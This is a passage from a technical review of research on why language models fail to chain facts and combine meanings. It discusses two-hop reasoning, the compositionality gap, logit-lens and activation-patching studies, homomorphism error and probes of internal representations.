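This fits Zhang and colleagues' version of the layer explanation, though it may look like evidence against the explanation. When Llama learned where Hay was born, the name "Hay" was in the input. The upper layers could learn to look up the birthplace of someone whose name the model had read, without learning to do so for someone the model had identified itself. Balesni and colleagues similarly suggested that a model may represent an entity differently as an output and as an input. Their training data also contained only one combination for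 every two facts in the 450 chains, which may have been too few.

The models did better when the second fact came from pretraining. After Llama learned that Scala is the favorite programming language of Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, an invented person, it could sometimes say who created her favorite language or when it was released, even when the question didn't name Scala. Accuracy averaged about 20% across 17 sets of such facts, while the model answered about 65% of single questions about the real entities. This surprised Balesni and colleagues, but it resembles the eight-layer model's success when the first fact had appeared only on its own and the second had been used in combinations. Pretraining text has probably used facts about Scala in many combinations. The invented fact always came first, so the experiment doesn't test the prediction, from Zhang and colleagues' explanation, that the model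 would fail if that fact came second.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, also controlled the pretraining. They trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For one group of people, they added text that combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The other group appeared only in ordinary biographies. They tried nine kinds of additional text, then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the first group.

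The best mixture produced 76% accuracy on two-hop questions about other people in the first group, but no mixture scored above 2% on the second group. With the best mixture, the model still answered 82% of single questions about the second group, and in another condition it answered 97%, so forgetting single facts doesn't explain all the two-hop failures. It could explain some, because some mixtures made the model forget many single facts about that group. Without additional text, larger models did no better, and those with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all scored 1% on two-hop questions about the second group.

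When the additional text always named the friend, accuracy on the first group's two-hop questions stayed at 2%. When it left the name out, accuracy was 54% with sentences and 71% with a structured data format. If the text names the friend, the lower layers can look up the second fact in the usual way, so the text may not train the upper layers to look it up.

Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can't chain facts about people it has never seen in a combination. Their experiment can't show which step fails, because each person's friends and enemies belong to the same group as that person, so a two-hop question about the second group always involves two isolated facts.

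Ordinary pretrained models are less limited, but they still often fail to chain facts. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three open models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 two-hop questions. The models recalled nearly every individual fact but answered only 11 to 14 of the questions correctly, a shortfall known as the compositionality gap. They often answered with the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. This error would be expected if the upper layers output whatever entity the lower layers have found, but it could have other causes.

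Larger models do better. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* tested whether models could directly answer questions such as which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. GPT-4 answered 9.7% correctly, Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and Gemini 3 Pro answered 60%, though there is a small chance that hidden reasoning inflated Gemini's score. All three models are now more than a year old, but even they can sometimes work out a bridge and use it to look up a second fact. Opus 4 scored 52% on a set of better-known facts, as we would expect if facts that appear in more combinations are easier to chain.

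Layer order can't fully explain these models' failures. Adding a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question raised Opus 4's score from 17% to 31%. The extra tokens give the model more positions at which to compute, but information still moves only upward through the layers, so they can't carry a bridge entity from the upper layers back to the lower ones.

### When both facts are in the prompt

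If both facts are in the prompt, a model can use attention to find the first and then the second, instead of retrieving them from its weights. Balesni and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B could answer some two-hop questions directly in this setting without fine-tuning, even when the prompt also contained ten irrelevant chains.

But models don't necessarily follow the right chain. In *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B prompts stating, for example, that a species belongs to a genus and that the genus belongs to a family, then asked for the species' family. The model did well when the prompt contained a single chain, but it could have done so by picking the only family mentioned. Adding one irrelevant chain roughly halved the probability of the right answer, and the model rated the wrong family about as likely as the right one.

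Guo and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer on prompts with five chains to see how a network learns to choose. At first, it guessed among the five endpoints. It could recognize an endpoint because a bridge appears in two facts, once as the answer and once as the subject, while an endpoint appears only as an answer. After about 800 steps, accuracy rose abruptly to nearly 100%. If the prompt states that A leads to B and B leads to C, the trained network finds C from A as follows:

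1. In the first layer, B stores the fact that A came before it, and C stores the fact that B came before it.
2. In the second layer, the question about A finds the entry that stores A and copies B.
3. In the third layer, the question uses B to find the entry that stores B and copies C.

Guo and colleagues predicted that a language model trained to do this with one irrelevant chain in the prompt could also do it with more. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 1,000 prompts with one irrelevant chain each, and it gave the right answer a high probability even when prompts had four. They didn't trace the same three steps inside Llama, so it may use a somewhat different method.

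Fine-tuning worked much better here than it did for the learned facts in Balesni and colleagues' experiments. This is probably because attention can match any name in the prompt, so the model can reuse one procedure for every chain. When a fact is stored in the weights, the upper layers must also be able to look up that particular fact.

Pretraining alone may not teach this procedure quickly. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, pretrained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one to two trillion tokens. In one test, the prompt gives the birth years of three people, then says which of them shares a birth year with each of three others. The model has to give the birth year of one of these three others, and guessing among the three years gives 33% accuracy.

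Only the transformers with 8 billion parameters clearly beat guessing. They scored about 50%, and lost most of their advantage when Allen-Zhu added 500 tokens of unrelated text. In a similar test that stated the year directly and had no unrelated text, all the models trained on one trillion tokens scored at least 99%. A lack of facts in the upper layers can't explain the two-hop failure, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. These models seem not to have learned to use the result of one lookup in another.

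Allen-Zhu argues that this kind of skill is hard to add after pretraining and recommends including reasoning examples early. But Guo and colleagues succeeded with 1,000 prompts, which suggests that it can sometimes be easy to add, at least for prompts that all follow a similar pattern.

More capable models can reliably chain facts given in the prompt. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 31% on two-hop questions about learned facts, worse than Opus 4. It answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly when the prompt included tables of the relevant facts and repeated both the problem and the tables.

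## Answering without computing the intermediate result

The layer explanation assumes that a model answers a two-hop question by finding the bridge entity and then looking up a fact about it. But a model might go straight from the question to the answer, as someone who has memorized the multiplication table knows that 7 × 8 is 56 without adding. To find out whether such shortcuts explain failures, researchers first have to distinguish failing to combine facts from not knowing them.

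### Measuring the compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of composed questions that a model gets wrong, counting only those whose two steps it can answer separately. Suppose someone asks a model 100 two-hop questions, along with the two single questions behind each one, and gets these results:

| | Two-hop answer right | Two-hop answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both single answers right | 30 | 20 |
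| At least one single answer wrong | 5 | 45 |

The gap is 20 / (30 + 20), or 40%, and overall accuracy is 35%. The gap and accuracy can rise together. For example, if the model learns the missing facts for 20 of the 45 questions in the bottom right cell but can combine those facts to answer only 8 of the 20, its accuracy rises to 43% and its gap rises to 32 / 70, or about 46%.

Press and colleagues documented the gap in 2022 by asking GPT-3 models two-hop questions about celebrities and other encyclopedic subjects. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) recounts that work and measures the gap in newer models on 18 tasks. Some rows in the table below cover several tasks.

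| First step | Second step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite of a word | Spanish, German or French translation | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Author, musical artist or film director | Birth year | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
| Country of a landmark or park | Capital | Taq-i Kisra → Iraq → Baghdad |
| Person's university | Founder or year | Ezra Abbot → Bowdoin College → James Bowdoin |
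| Company behind a product | Chief executive or headquarters | NES-101 → Nintendo → Shuntaro Furukawa |
| Add 10, add 100, or take the remainder after dividing by 20 | Double | 699 → 709 → 1418 |
| Number in words to digits | Double | one hundred and forty-eight → 148 → 296 |
| Drop the last letter | Reverse the word | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |
| Rotate a color's hue by 120° | Name the color | 8a735a → 598a73 → dimgray |

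Each prompt contains ten random examples and then a new input. For the song task, the prompt lists ten song titles, each followed by a year, and the model has to give the year for an eleventh. The prompt doesn't include the steps, so the model has to infer that the year is the artist's birth year, not the song's release year. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested the separate steps with similar prompts and scored all answers by exact match.

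Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B failed to compose the steps in 20% to 100% of the examples where it could do each step separately. It was no better at composing in tasks where it could do the steps for more of the examples. The r² between the two rates, which is the share of variation in one explained by a linear relationship with the other, was 0.00.

Khandelwal and Pavlick compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each.

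| Model | Gap | Larger or reasoning model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B | 72% | Llama 3 405B | 39% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 74% | OLMo 2 32B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41% | DeepSeek-R1 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | o4-mini | 18% |

Larger models had smaller gaps, but the improvement slowed with size, and the instruction-tuned 405B version of Llama 3 did no better than the 70B model. DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini could use up to 2,000 tokens of reasoning before answering, while the others answered directly. OpenAI has not published how GPT-4o and o4-mini differ, so reasoning alone may not explain the drop from 49% to 18%.

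Part of the gap seems to come from prompts that don't name the task. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. The figures in the table therefore partly reflect how well a model can work out the task from ten examples.

But models also show a gap when the question spells out both steps. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested two models on MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops. Their counts imply a gap of 41% on two-hop questions and 59% on three-hop questions for Llama 3 8B, and 56% and 73% for the older GPT-J-6B. *Omanic* (2026) reports that on another set of multi-hop questions, models answering directly averaged only about 60% accuracy even when they got every single-hop question right.

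A correct answer to a single question may also be luck. *Composition Collapse* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as known only if a model answered several rewordings of the question consistently and correctly. On questions about dates and the order of events, this lowered the measured failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points, depending on the model, so lucky guesses account for only a small part of the gap.

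Yu and colleagues also found that models with nearly equal knowledge can differ greatly in how well they combine it. Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and DeepHermes-3 all gave stable answers to 88–90% of the single questions. When asked which of two events came first, they failed on 0%, 12% and 47% of cases where they knew both dates. These percentages come from only 17 to 25 cases per model, and the questions compare two facts instead of chaining them. Still, the results suggest that training can change how well a model combines facts without changing which facts it knows. Yu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on composed questions. Its failure rate on questions that combine four facts fell by 45 to 62 points, while the stability of its answers to single questions changed by only 1 to 3 points.

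The newest models answer much longer chains directly. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, an informal test from September 2026, asked for the most famous physicist whose first name starts with the same three letters as the grain used to brew the national drink of the country whose flag is a red disc on white. GPT-6 Astra was right in all 20 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in one. The test didn't check whether the models knew each fact separately, so it can't be used to calculate a compositionality gap.

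### Two routes to a correct answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick used the logit lens to look for the intermediate value inside Llama 3 3B. At each layer, they applied the lens to the vectors at the positions of the new input and the start of its answer, then ranked the input, the intermediate value and the final answer among all tokens. Each value's score is 1 divided by its best rank, so a value ranked second scores 0.5. They used the intermediate value's highest score in any layer to measure how visible it was. They kept only examples where the model could do each step, and left out six tasks where it composed fewer than ten of these correctly.

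When the model has to find a word's opposite and translate it into Spanish, the English opposite ("authentic" for "bogus") becomes detectable inside the network before the Spanish word ("auténtico"). When it has to give the birth year of a film's director, the year appears without any detectable trace of the director. The model writes no intermediate step in either task, but it seems to compute one internally in the first and to go directly to the answer in the second.

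The intermediate value scored either below 0.1 or at least 0.5 in 82% of examples, so most fall clearly on one side. Results can also differ between tasks with the same formal structure. When the model had to add a number and then double the sum, the visibility of the sum depended on whether the number was 10 or 100.

A model could learn to skip the intermediate result from pretraining text that mentions the start and end of a chain together. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that has often read "Scarlett Johansson" near "United States" might answer correctly without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together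 in training.

### A single shift from input to answer

Khandelwal and Pavlick found that the direct route is more common when one vector shift leads from the inputs of a task to its final answers. Suppose that vectors had only two numbers instead of thousands, and that a model represented three films and their directors' birth years like this:

| Film | Film's vector | Birth year | Year's vector | Difference |
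|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cape Fear | (1, 1) | 1942 | (5, 0) | (4, −1) |
| Titanic | (3, 2) | 1954 | (7, 1) | (4, −1) |
| Psycho | (2, 5) | 1899 | (6, 4) | (4, −1) |

The difference is the same in every row, so the model can get from any of these films to its director's birth year by adding (4, −1). If the vector for "Jaws" is (4, 3), adding this gives (8, 2). If 1946 is the year closest to that point, the model gets the right answer without representing Steven Spielberg.

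Now suppose the three years were at (5, 0), (2, 6) and (0, 1). The differences would be (4, −1), (−1, 4) and (−2, −4), which average about (0.3, −0.3). Adding that average to a film's position wouldn't give the year for any of the three films, so the model would need some other method.

For each real task, Khandelwal and Pavlick used 100 examples to estimate a shift from the average of the input's token embeddings to the output matrix's vector for the first token of the answer. They then measured how close the shift came to the right vectors on the remaining examples. The closer it came, the less visible the intermediate value tended to be, with an r² of 0.65 across tasks. In four other Llama 3 and OLMo 2 models, r² was between 0.61 and 0.75.

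The correlation is fairly strong, but it comes from about a dozen tasks, three of which differ only in the language of the translation. It also depends on how the vectors are read: when Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated the analysis with a patchscope, which inserts a vector into a different prompt and reads the model's prediction, r² fell to 0.30. A shift for the second step alone (0.51) predicted the route nearly as well as one for the whole task, while a shift for the first step predicted almost nothing (0.02). The route may therefore depend on what kind of answer the second step requires, such as a year or a translation, at least as much as on whether the whole task forms a single shift.

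The birth-year tasks may also be easier than they look. The analysis covers only the first token of each answer, and Llama 3 splits four-digit numbers after the third digit, so the first token of 1942 is "194". A model could probably guess a director's decade of birth from a film's period and style without identifying the director.

### Whether the direct route explains failures

If direct routes caused the compositionality gap, models should do worse on tasks where the intermediate value is hard to detect inside the model. Khandelwal and Pavlick found only a weak relationship between accuracy and how detectable the value was in Llama 3 3B, with an r² of 0.22. In the four other models, r² ranged from 0.08 to 0.45.

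The intermediate value is often visible when the model fails, too. Across all tasks combined, it was clearer in correct answers than in wrong ones, but probably because the two groups drew on different mixes of tasks. Within individual tasks, wrong answers often had a clear trace of it. This fits the evidence that upper layers may fail to look up the second fact after lower layers have found the bridge entity. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) cites a similar finding, that signs of the first step grow stronger in larger models while performance on the second step hardly changes.

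The direct route may still limit how well a model handles new combinations. In the toy example, the shift (4, −1) leads from a film to its director's birth year but not to the director's birthplace. A model that represents Martin Scorsese as an intermediate step could use that representation to answer either question. Khandelwal and Pavlick expect step-by-step processing to generalize better for this reason, but they did not test the idea. A direct route would also fit the failure of Chen and colleagues' fine-tuned model on new pairs, since the model may have learned "A+B" as one long transformation.

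### Visible values and the values a model uses

An intermediate value that the logit lens reveals may not affect the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick tested this by patching activations between tasks that share a first step. For example, one run finds the German for the opposite of "excessive", and another finds the Spanish for the opposite of "bogus". They could take a vector from the first run, at the point where "insufficient" is most visible, and insert it into the second. If the later layers use the intermediate value, the output should move from "auténtico" toward the Spanish for "insufficient".

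In the translation tasks, the original answer fell sharply and the predicted Spanish word rose by about a fifth as much, so the later layers seem to use the intermediate value. But the German word for "insufficient" rose by about as much as the Spanish word, so the patched vector also carried something about the German task. Effects were smaller in the two tasks about companies. In the arithmetic tasks, patching mainly transferred the other task's final answer, which gives little reason to think the model was using the visible sum.

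The logit lens can also miss values that a model uses, especially in lower layers. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Anthropic's Claude models, introduces a correction called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the researchers measured how small changes to a vector affect the final layer at the same and later positions, and averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix. They multiply the vector by this matrix before applying the usual output matrix. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens began to recover intermediate values between roughly 38% and 58% of the way through the layers, where the logit lens mostly missed them. Over all layers, its advantage on two-hop questions was modest.

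Some of the values the lens recovered clearly affected the answer. When the model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing the "spider" component with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-hop prompts produced the answer implied by the new value in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate value worked only in layers earlier than those where swapping the answer worked, so the intermediate vector probably did not just encode the answer.

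An intermediate result is particularly easy to miss when it is a name that spans several tokens. Asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, Claude answered "Russian". Swapping a vector for the whole name "Tchaikovsky" with one for "Beethoven" changed the answer to "German", but swapping the vectors for the first fragments of the names did not. Khandelwal and Pavlick identified each value by its first token, so they could have missed a director whom Llama 3 3B represented by full name. However, the Claude prompts spell out both steps, and the models are different, so these results don't show that Llama 3 3B finds the director undetected.

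A model might also combine the two routes. Liu and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE. On four-hop questions that the model answered correctly, they could read the final answer at the end of the question from layer 4.2 on average, but they couldn't read the first bridge entity at the subject's position until layer 5.6. They suggest that early layers recall several likely entities at once and that later layers select among them. However, readings from such early layers are noisy, and on two-hop questions the bridge entity became readable before the answer, as expected if the model works step by step.

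## Whether representations of wholes are built from those of parts

Another explanation is that models fail on new combinations because their representations have too little compositional structure. If the vector for "jump twice" bears no regular relation to the vector for "jump", later layers can't treat the phrase as another case of "twice", and what the model learned from "walk twice" doesn't carry over.

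The network may lack the structure and store "jump twice" and "walk twice" as unrelated items, or the structure may be present but not used by later layers. Training would need to change the representations in the first case and the layers that should use them in the second. Test scores can't distinguish the two cases, because both can produce the same wrong answers.

### Systematic behavior and systematic representations

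Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) argue in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that researchers often confuse two kinds of systematicity. A model is behaviorally systematic if it gives the right answers for new combinations. It is representationally systematic if each part contributes about the same thing to the representation of every whole that contains it. Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument was about representations, but tests like SCAN and COGS measure only behavior.

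A model can perform well without systematic representations. Vegner and colleagues cite an experiment by Vafa and colleagues, who trained a transformer on taxi journeys in Manhattan. The model predicted the next turn very well, but the map implied by its routes contained impossible roads. When the researchers forced it to take detours, far fewer of its routes were valid.

A model can also have the information it needs to handle new combinations but not use it. Vegner and colleagues describe a small transformer that Kobayashi and colleagues trained on problems defined by combinations of hidden variables. The researchers could decode the variables from its activations, but it failed on new combinations. It succeeded only when they added a second network that took the decoded variables as input.

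### Homomorphism error

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) proposes a way to measure compositional structure. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves an operation. For example, doubling preserves addition, because doubling 3 + 4 gives the same result as doubling each number and then adding. Squaring does not preserve addition, because (3 + 4)² is 49 but 3² + 4² is 25.

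In a language model, the mapping goes from expressions to vectors. Let Φ(e) be the vector for expression e at some layer, and let e₁ ∘ e₂ be the combination of two expressions. Researchers train an operator ⋆ to predict the vector for the whole from the vectors for its parts. The homomorphism error is the average distance d between the real vector and the prediction:

HE = E[d(Φ(e₁ ∘ e₂), Φ(e₁) ⋆ Φ(e₂))].

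An and Du measure the distance as mean squared error. For a modifier such as "twice", they train a separate operator that receives only the verb's vector.

Suppose vectors have only two numbers and the operator for "twice" must be a 2 × 2 matrix. The table shows two imaginary models that represent the verbs identically but the phrases differently.

| Verb | Vector for verb | Verb + "twice" in model A | Best prediction for A | Verb + "twice" in model B | Best prediction for B |
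|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jump | (1, 0) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 1) |
| walk | (0, 1) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, −1) |
| look | (1, 1) | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | (5, −1) | (4, 0) |

In model A, "twice" always swaps the two numbers and doubles them, so the error is 0. No matrix fits all three phrases in model B. The best one turns (x, y) into (x + 3y, x − y) and is off by 1 on every number, so the mean squared error is 1. Model A's rule, which model B lacks, also applies to new phrases. If the vector for "run" is (2, 1), the rule puts "run twice" at (2, 4), where later layers may be able to treat it like the other "twice" phrases.

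The result depends on which operators the researchers allow. A flexible enough operator could fit model B perfectly by treating each verb as a special case. An and Du average the errors of a linear operator, a bilinear one and a small neural network. The error also depends on the size of the vectors. Halving every number in model B's vectors would cut its error to 0.25 without making it any more compositional.

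### Homomorphism error in small transformers

An and Du trained small transformers from scratch on SCAN-like commands such as "jump twice then look". In most experiments, the training commands contained at most two verbs, while the test commands contained 5 to 12. In the main experiment, they inserted up to 15 meaningless words, such as "foo" and "bar", at random positions in the training commands without changing the correct answers. They added none to the test commands. The table gives approximate results for this and two other experiments.

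| Change in training or model | Modifier error | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From no noise words to 15 | rose from 0.002 to 0.012 | fell from 47% to 42% |
| From one verb per command to two or more | fell from 0.015–0.018 to 0.005–0.007 | rose from 35–47% to 40–60% |
| From 1 layer to 10 | no clear trend | 40–60% throughout |

Across the noise levels, modifier error predicted accuracy with an r² of 0.73. This figure is less impressive than it sounds because it comes from fitting a quadratic or cubic curve to at most 16 noise levels, and average accuracy varied by only about five points. Noise could also have raised modifier error and lowered accuracy without either affecting the other.

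To test for a causal effect, An and Du trained other models to minimize

L = L(prediction) + λ × HE,

where the first term is the usual loss for predicting tokens, HE is the average modifier error at layers 2 and 4, and λ sets its weight. Compared with ordinary models trained with the same noise and random seeds, these models had a lower modifier error (p = 0.0001) and higher accuracy (p = 0.023). An and Du report that accuracy rose in nearly all configurations but do not state the average gain. It was probably modest, since even 15 noise words had cost only about five points.

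It's unclear that this training made the representations more compositional, because of how An and Du define the vector for a whole phrase. They take the average of the vectors at its words:

Φ(jump twice) = ½(h(jump) + h(twice)).

If the vector at "jump" is (2, 0) and the vector at "twice" is (0, 4), the vector for the phrase is their average, (1, 2). In the training experiment, the operator receives both word vectors and has to predict this average. It could do this perfectly for any two vectors, whether or not the model had combined the words' meanings.

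When An and Du measure modifier error, they give the operator only the verb's vector, which makes the task harder. The error depends on how well the vector at "jump" predicts the vector at "twice". If the vector at "twice" were the same after every verb, the prediction would be perfect even though the model had combined nothing. Conversely, noise words earlier in the command can change the vector at "twice" through attention, so part of the rise in error may just reflect more varied surrounding words.

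This definition may also explain why the error for sequences joined by "then" hardly changed with noise. For sequences, the operator receives the vectors for both segments, and the target is again their average, so noise would have little effect on the calculation. An and Du instead take the result as a sign that noise mainly disrupts modifiers.

The accuracy scores are also hard to interpret. An and Du define accuracy as the percentage of output sequences that the model predicts correctly. Models trained on single-verb commands had never seen "then", yet they scored 35–47% on commands that use it at least four times. They are very unlikely to have produced that many fully correct outputs, so the scores probably include partial credit.

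Finally, the test commands are longer than the training commands but don't necessarily contain new pairs of verb and modifier. A model that has seen "jump twice" and "look thrice" many times may fail only because the command has twelve verbs. The study therefore tests productivity more than systematicity. An and Du also leave open whether homomorphism error predicts anything in large pretrained models.

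### Adjectives and nouns in pretrained models

Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, report results that favor unused structure. They compared the answers of 12 pretrained models with information in the same models' activations, using three tests:

- **AddOne** asks whether a sentence with an adjective implies the sentence without it. "The runner set a new record" implies that the runner set a record, but "The alleged thief was arrested" does not imply that a thief was arrested.
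- **PLANE** asks whether an adjective carries over to a broader category. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant is not a small animal.
- **CompComb** has 45 sets of words such as "coat", "trenchcoat" and "turncoat", and asks which of the last two is closer in meaning to the first.

Each cell below gives scores for a base model, its instruction-tuned version and a larger model, in that order. CompComb scores are accuracies. The others are weighted F1 scores, which average the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" items in proportion to the number of each.

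| Family | AddOne | PLANE | CompComb |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 | 78.0 / 18.0 / 78.5 | 36.7 / 33.7 / 35.4 | 66.7 / 72.6 / 45.9 |
| CodeLlama | 78.5 / 75.4 / 54.9 | 33.3 / 42.7 / 33.3 | 95.6 / 71.1 / 93.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 77.6 / 20.9 / 12.6 | 33.3 / 34.6 / 38.1 | 77.0 / 73.3 / 71.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 78.5 / 29.6 / 59.8 | 33.3 / 33.3 / 36.8 | 77.0 / 73.3 / 45.2 |

Larger and instruction-tuned models often did worse than base models. Results from the models' internal representations were much more consistent. On AddOne and PLANE, linear probes predicted the right answer better than chance in all the model families, usually most accurately in the middle layers. For CompComb, Dhar and colleagues checked whether the vector for "coat" was closer to "trenchcoat" than to "turncoat", and this comparison was also right more often than chance. They conclude that the models reliably encode compositional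 information but do not consistently use it to answer correctly.

Many of the scores, however, probably come from models that gave the same answer to every question. If half the correct answers are "yes", a model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.667 on the "yes" items and 0 on the "no" items, for a weighted average of 33.3%. Five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.3% on PLANE. Three models from different families each scored 78.49% on AddOne, which is what a constant answer would earn if it were right about 85% of the time. If these models did give constant answers, their scores are little evidence of whether they can combine adjectives with nouns.

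The comparison also favors the probes, which were trained on labeled examples, while the models were given only a prompt. A model fine-tuned on PLANE's training set of about 60,000 examples might answer as well as the probe, in which case the gap would come from unfamiliarity with the test. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis does not show whether the models use the information that the probes detect.

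### Information that a model contains but does not use

A probe can succeed without finding any composition. On PLANE, it might learn that "red" usually carries over to a broader category and "small" does not, then answer from the adjective alone. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a probe that seems to detect nouns and verbs may only recognize particular words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) explains that control probes, which learn a random label for each word, can expose such memorization.

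Even when a probe finds the right information, the model may not use it. A lower layer might compute what kind of adjective "alleged" is to help predict the next word, and the result might remain in the vector without affecting the answer to a later question. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this "leftover" information. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that many of the features a probe relies on have little effect on the model's behavior. The clusters of sentence transformations in Pythia-410M may also be unused, since nobody has shown that the model relies on them to transform sentences.

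A poor probe score doesn't prove that information is absent, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the vectors at the objects' positions changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors at those positions, but patching them did not affect the answer.

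A failed intervention is just as inconclusive. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) compared two toy models that predicted text about equally well. In one, changing the part of a vector that encodes a function or a language had almost exactly the intended effect in new contexts. The same changes worked much less well in the other model, which used a different form of attention. The weaker effect shows only that the second model had no reusable representation at the positions tested.

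### Training a model's geometry

Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, trained models to arrange their vectors more regularly and tested whether this improved their behavior. In their task, a model sees a made-up word such as "baf", chooses left or right, and then sees the correct response and its reward of $25 or $5. Two hidden contexts alternate without warning, and each switch reverses the correct choice for every word. After a mistake on "baf", a model should infer that the context has changed and reverse its choice for "teq" before seeing any feedback on "teq" in the new context.

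Zeng and Wang counted a session as successful if the model made this kind of reversal significantly more often than chance. Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters succeeded in 16.2% of sessions. Even in unsuccessful sessions, a linear classifier could identify the context with about 90% accuracy just before a new word appeared, so the failures were not simply due to missing information about the context.

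Successful sessions differed more clearly from unsuccessful ones in how regularly the vectors changed between contexts. Suppose the vector for trials where "left" is correct moves from (1, 0) to (1, 2) when the context changes, and the one for "right" moves from (3, 1) to (3, 3). Both shifts are (0, 2), so they are parallel and have a cosine similarity of 1. If the "right" vector had moved to (5, 1), the shifts would be perpendicular, with a similarity of 0. Parallel shifts let a later layer detect a change of context in the same way for either choice. Zeng and Wang's measure of parallelism was about 0.60 in unsuccessful sessions and 0.70 in successful ones.

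They then fine-tuned the models in two ways. One was ordinary prediction of responses and rewards in sample sessions, and the other used no prediction loss and only rewarded parallel shifts.

| Training | Successful sessions | Accuracy on the first word after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2% | 45% |
| Rewarding parallel shifts | 43.2% | 63% |
| Predicting responses and rewards | 76.1% | 77% |

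Rewarding parallel shifts only in the lower layers raised accuracy by about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Rewarding them in the middle layers raised it by 17 points, and in the higher layers by 21. Ordinary fine-tuning also made the shifts more parallel, without directly rewarding this.

These experiments are better evidence than a correlation because changing the geometry changed the behavior. But the geometric training grouped vectors by the true context, the correct choice and the reward, which gave the models information they would normally have to infer. The training may therefore have taught them more than a regular arrangement of vectors. A control that used the same labels without rewarding parallel shifts would help separate the effect of the labels from that of the geometry. The contexts also alternate 10 to 16 times per session, so most pairings of a word and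 a context have already occurred, and the task tests whether a model recognizes a familiar context more than whether it can handle a new combination.

### Joint dependence between words

Some information belongs to a combination rather than to any single part. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied prompts in which a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, and the same length of time separates May 13 from the 13th of a missing month. If the three given months are A, B and C, the model has to find the interval B − A and add it to C, which gives July.

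Arora and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B on every combination of three months and split the vector at the last position into separate terms:

φ(A, B, C) = μ + h(A) + h(B) + h(C) + h(A,B) + h(B,C) + h(C,A) + h(A,B,C).

Here μ is the average over all combinations, and terms such as h(A) are the separate effects of each month. An interaction term such as h(A,B) is the part of the two months' joint effect that remains after subtracting their separate effects. Suppose A and B each have two possible values, and one number in the vector is 1, 2, 3 and 8 for the four combinations. The average and separate effects add up to 0, 3, 4 and 7, which leaves interactions of +1, −1, −1 and +1. If the last number were 4 instead of 8, the interactions would all be zero.

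In the middle layers, h(A,B) depended mainly on the interval, so it was similar for January to March and April to June. The terms for B and C and for C and A were also organized by interval, although the task doesn't require those intervals. Arora and colleagues then removed one term at a time and checked whether the right month was still among the model's top three answers. Removing h(A,B) did the most damage at layers 15–17, and removing h(A,B,C) did the most after layer 17. Removing either of the other two interaction terms made almost no difference. A model can therefore contain orderly information about relations between words without using it for the task.

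Other interventions showed that the model uses the interval itself. Changing the interval encoded in h(A,B) shifted the answer by the corresponding number of months. Removing h(A,B) lowered accuracy, and replacing it with the term from a similar prompt about hours restored much of what was lost. The model therefore seems to have a representation of intervals that it can reuse across subjects, as a compositional system should. Arora and colleagues found a similar progression through the layers in six other models with 3 to 24 billion parameters.

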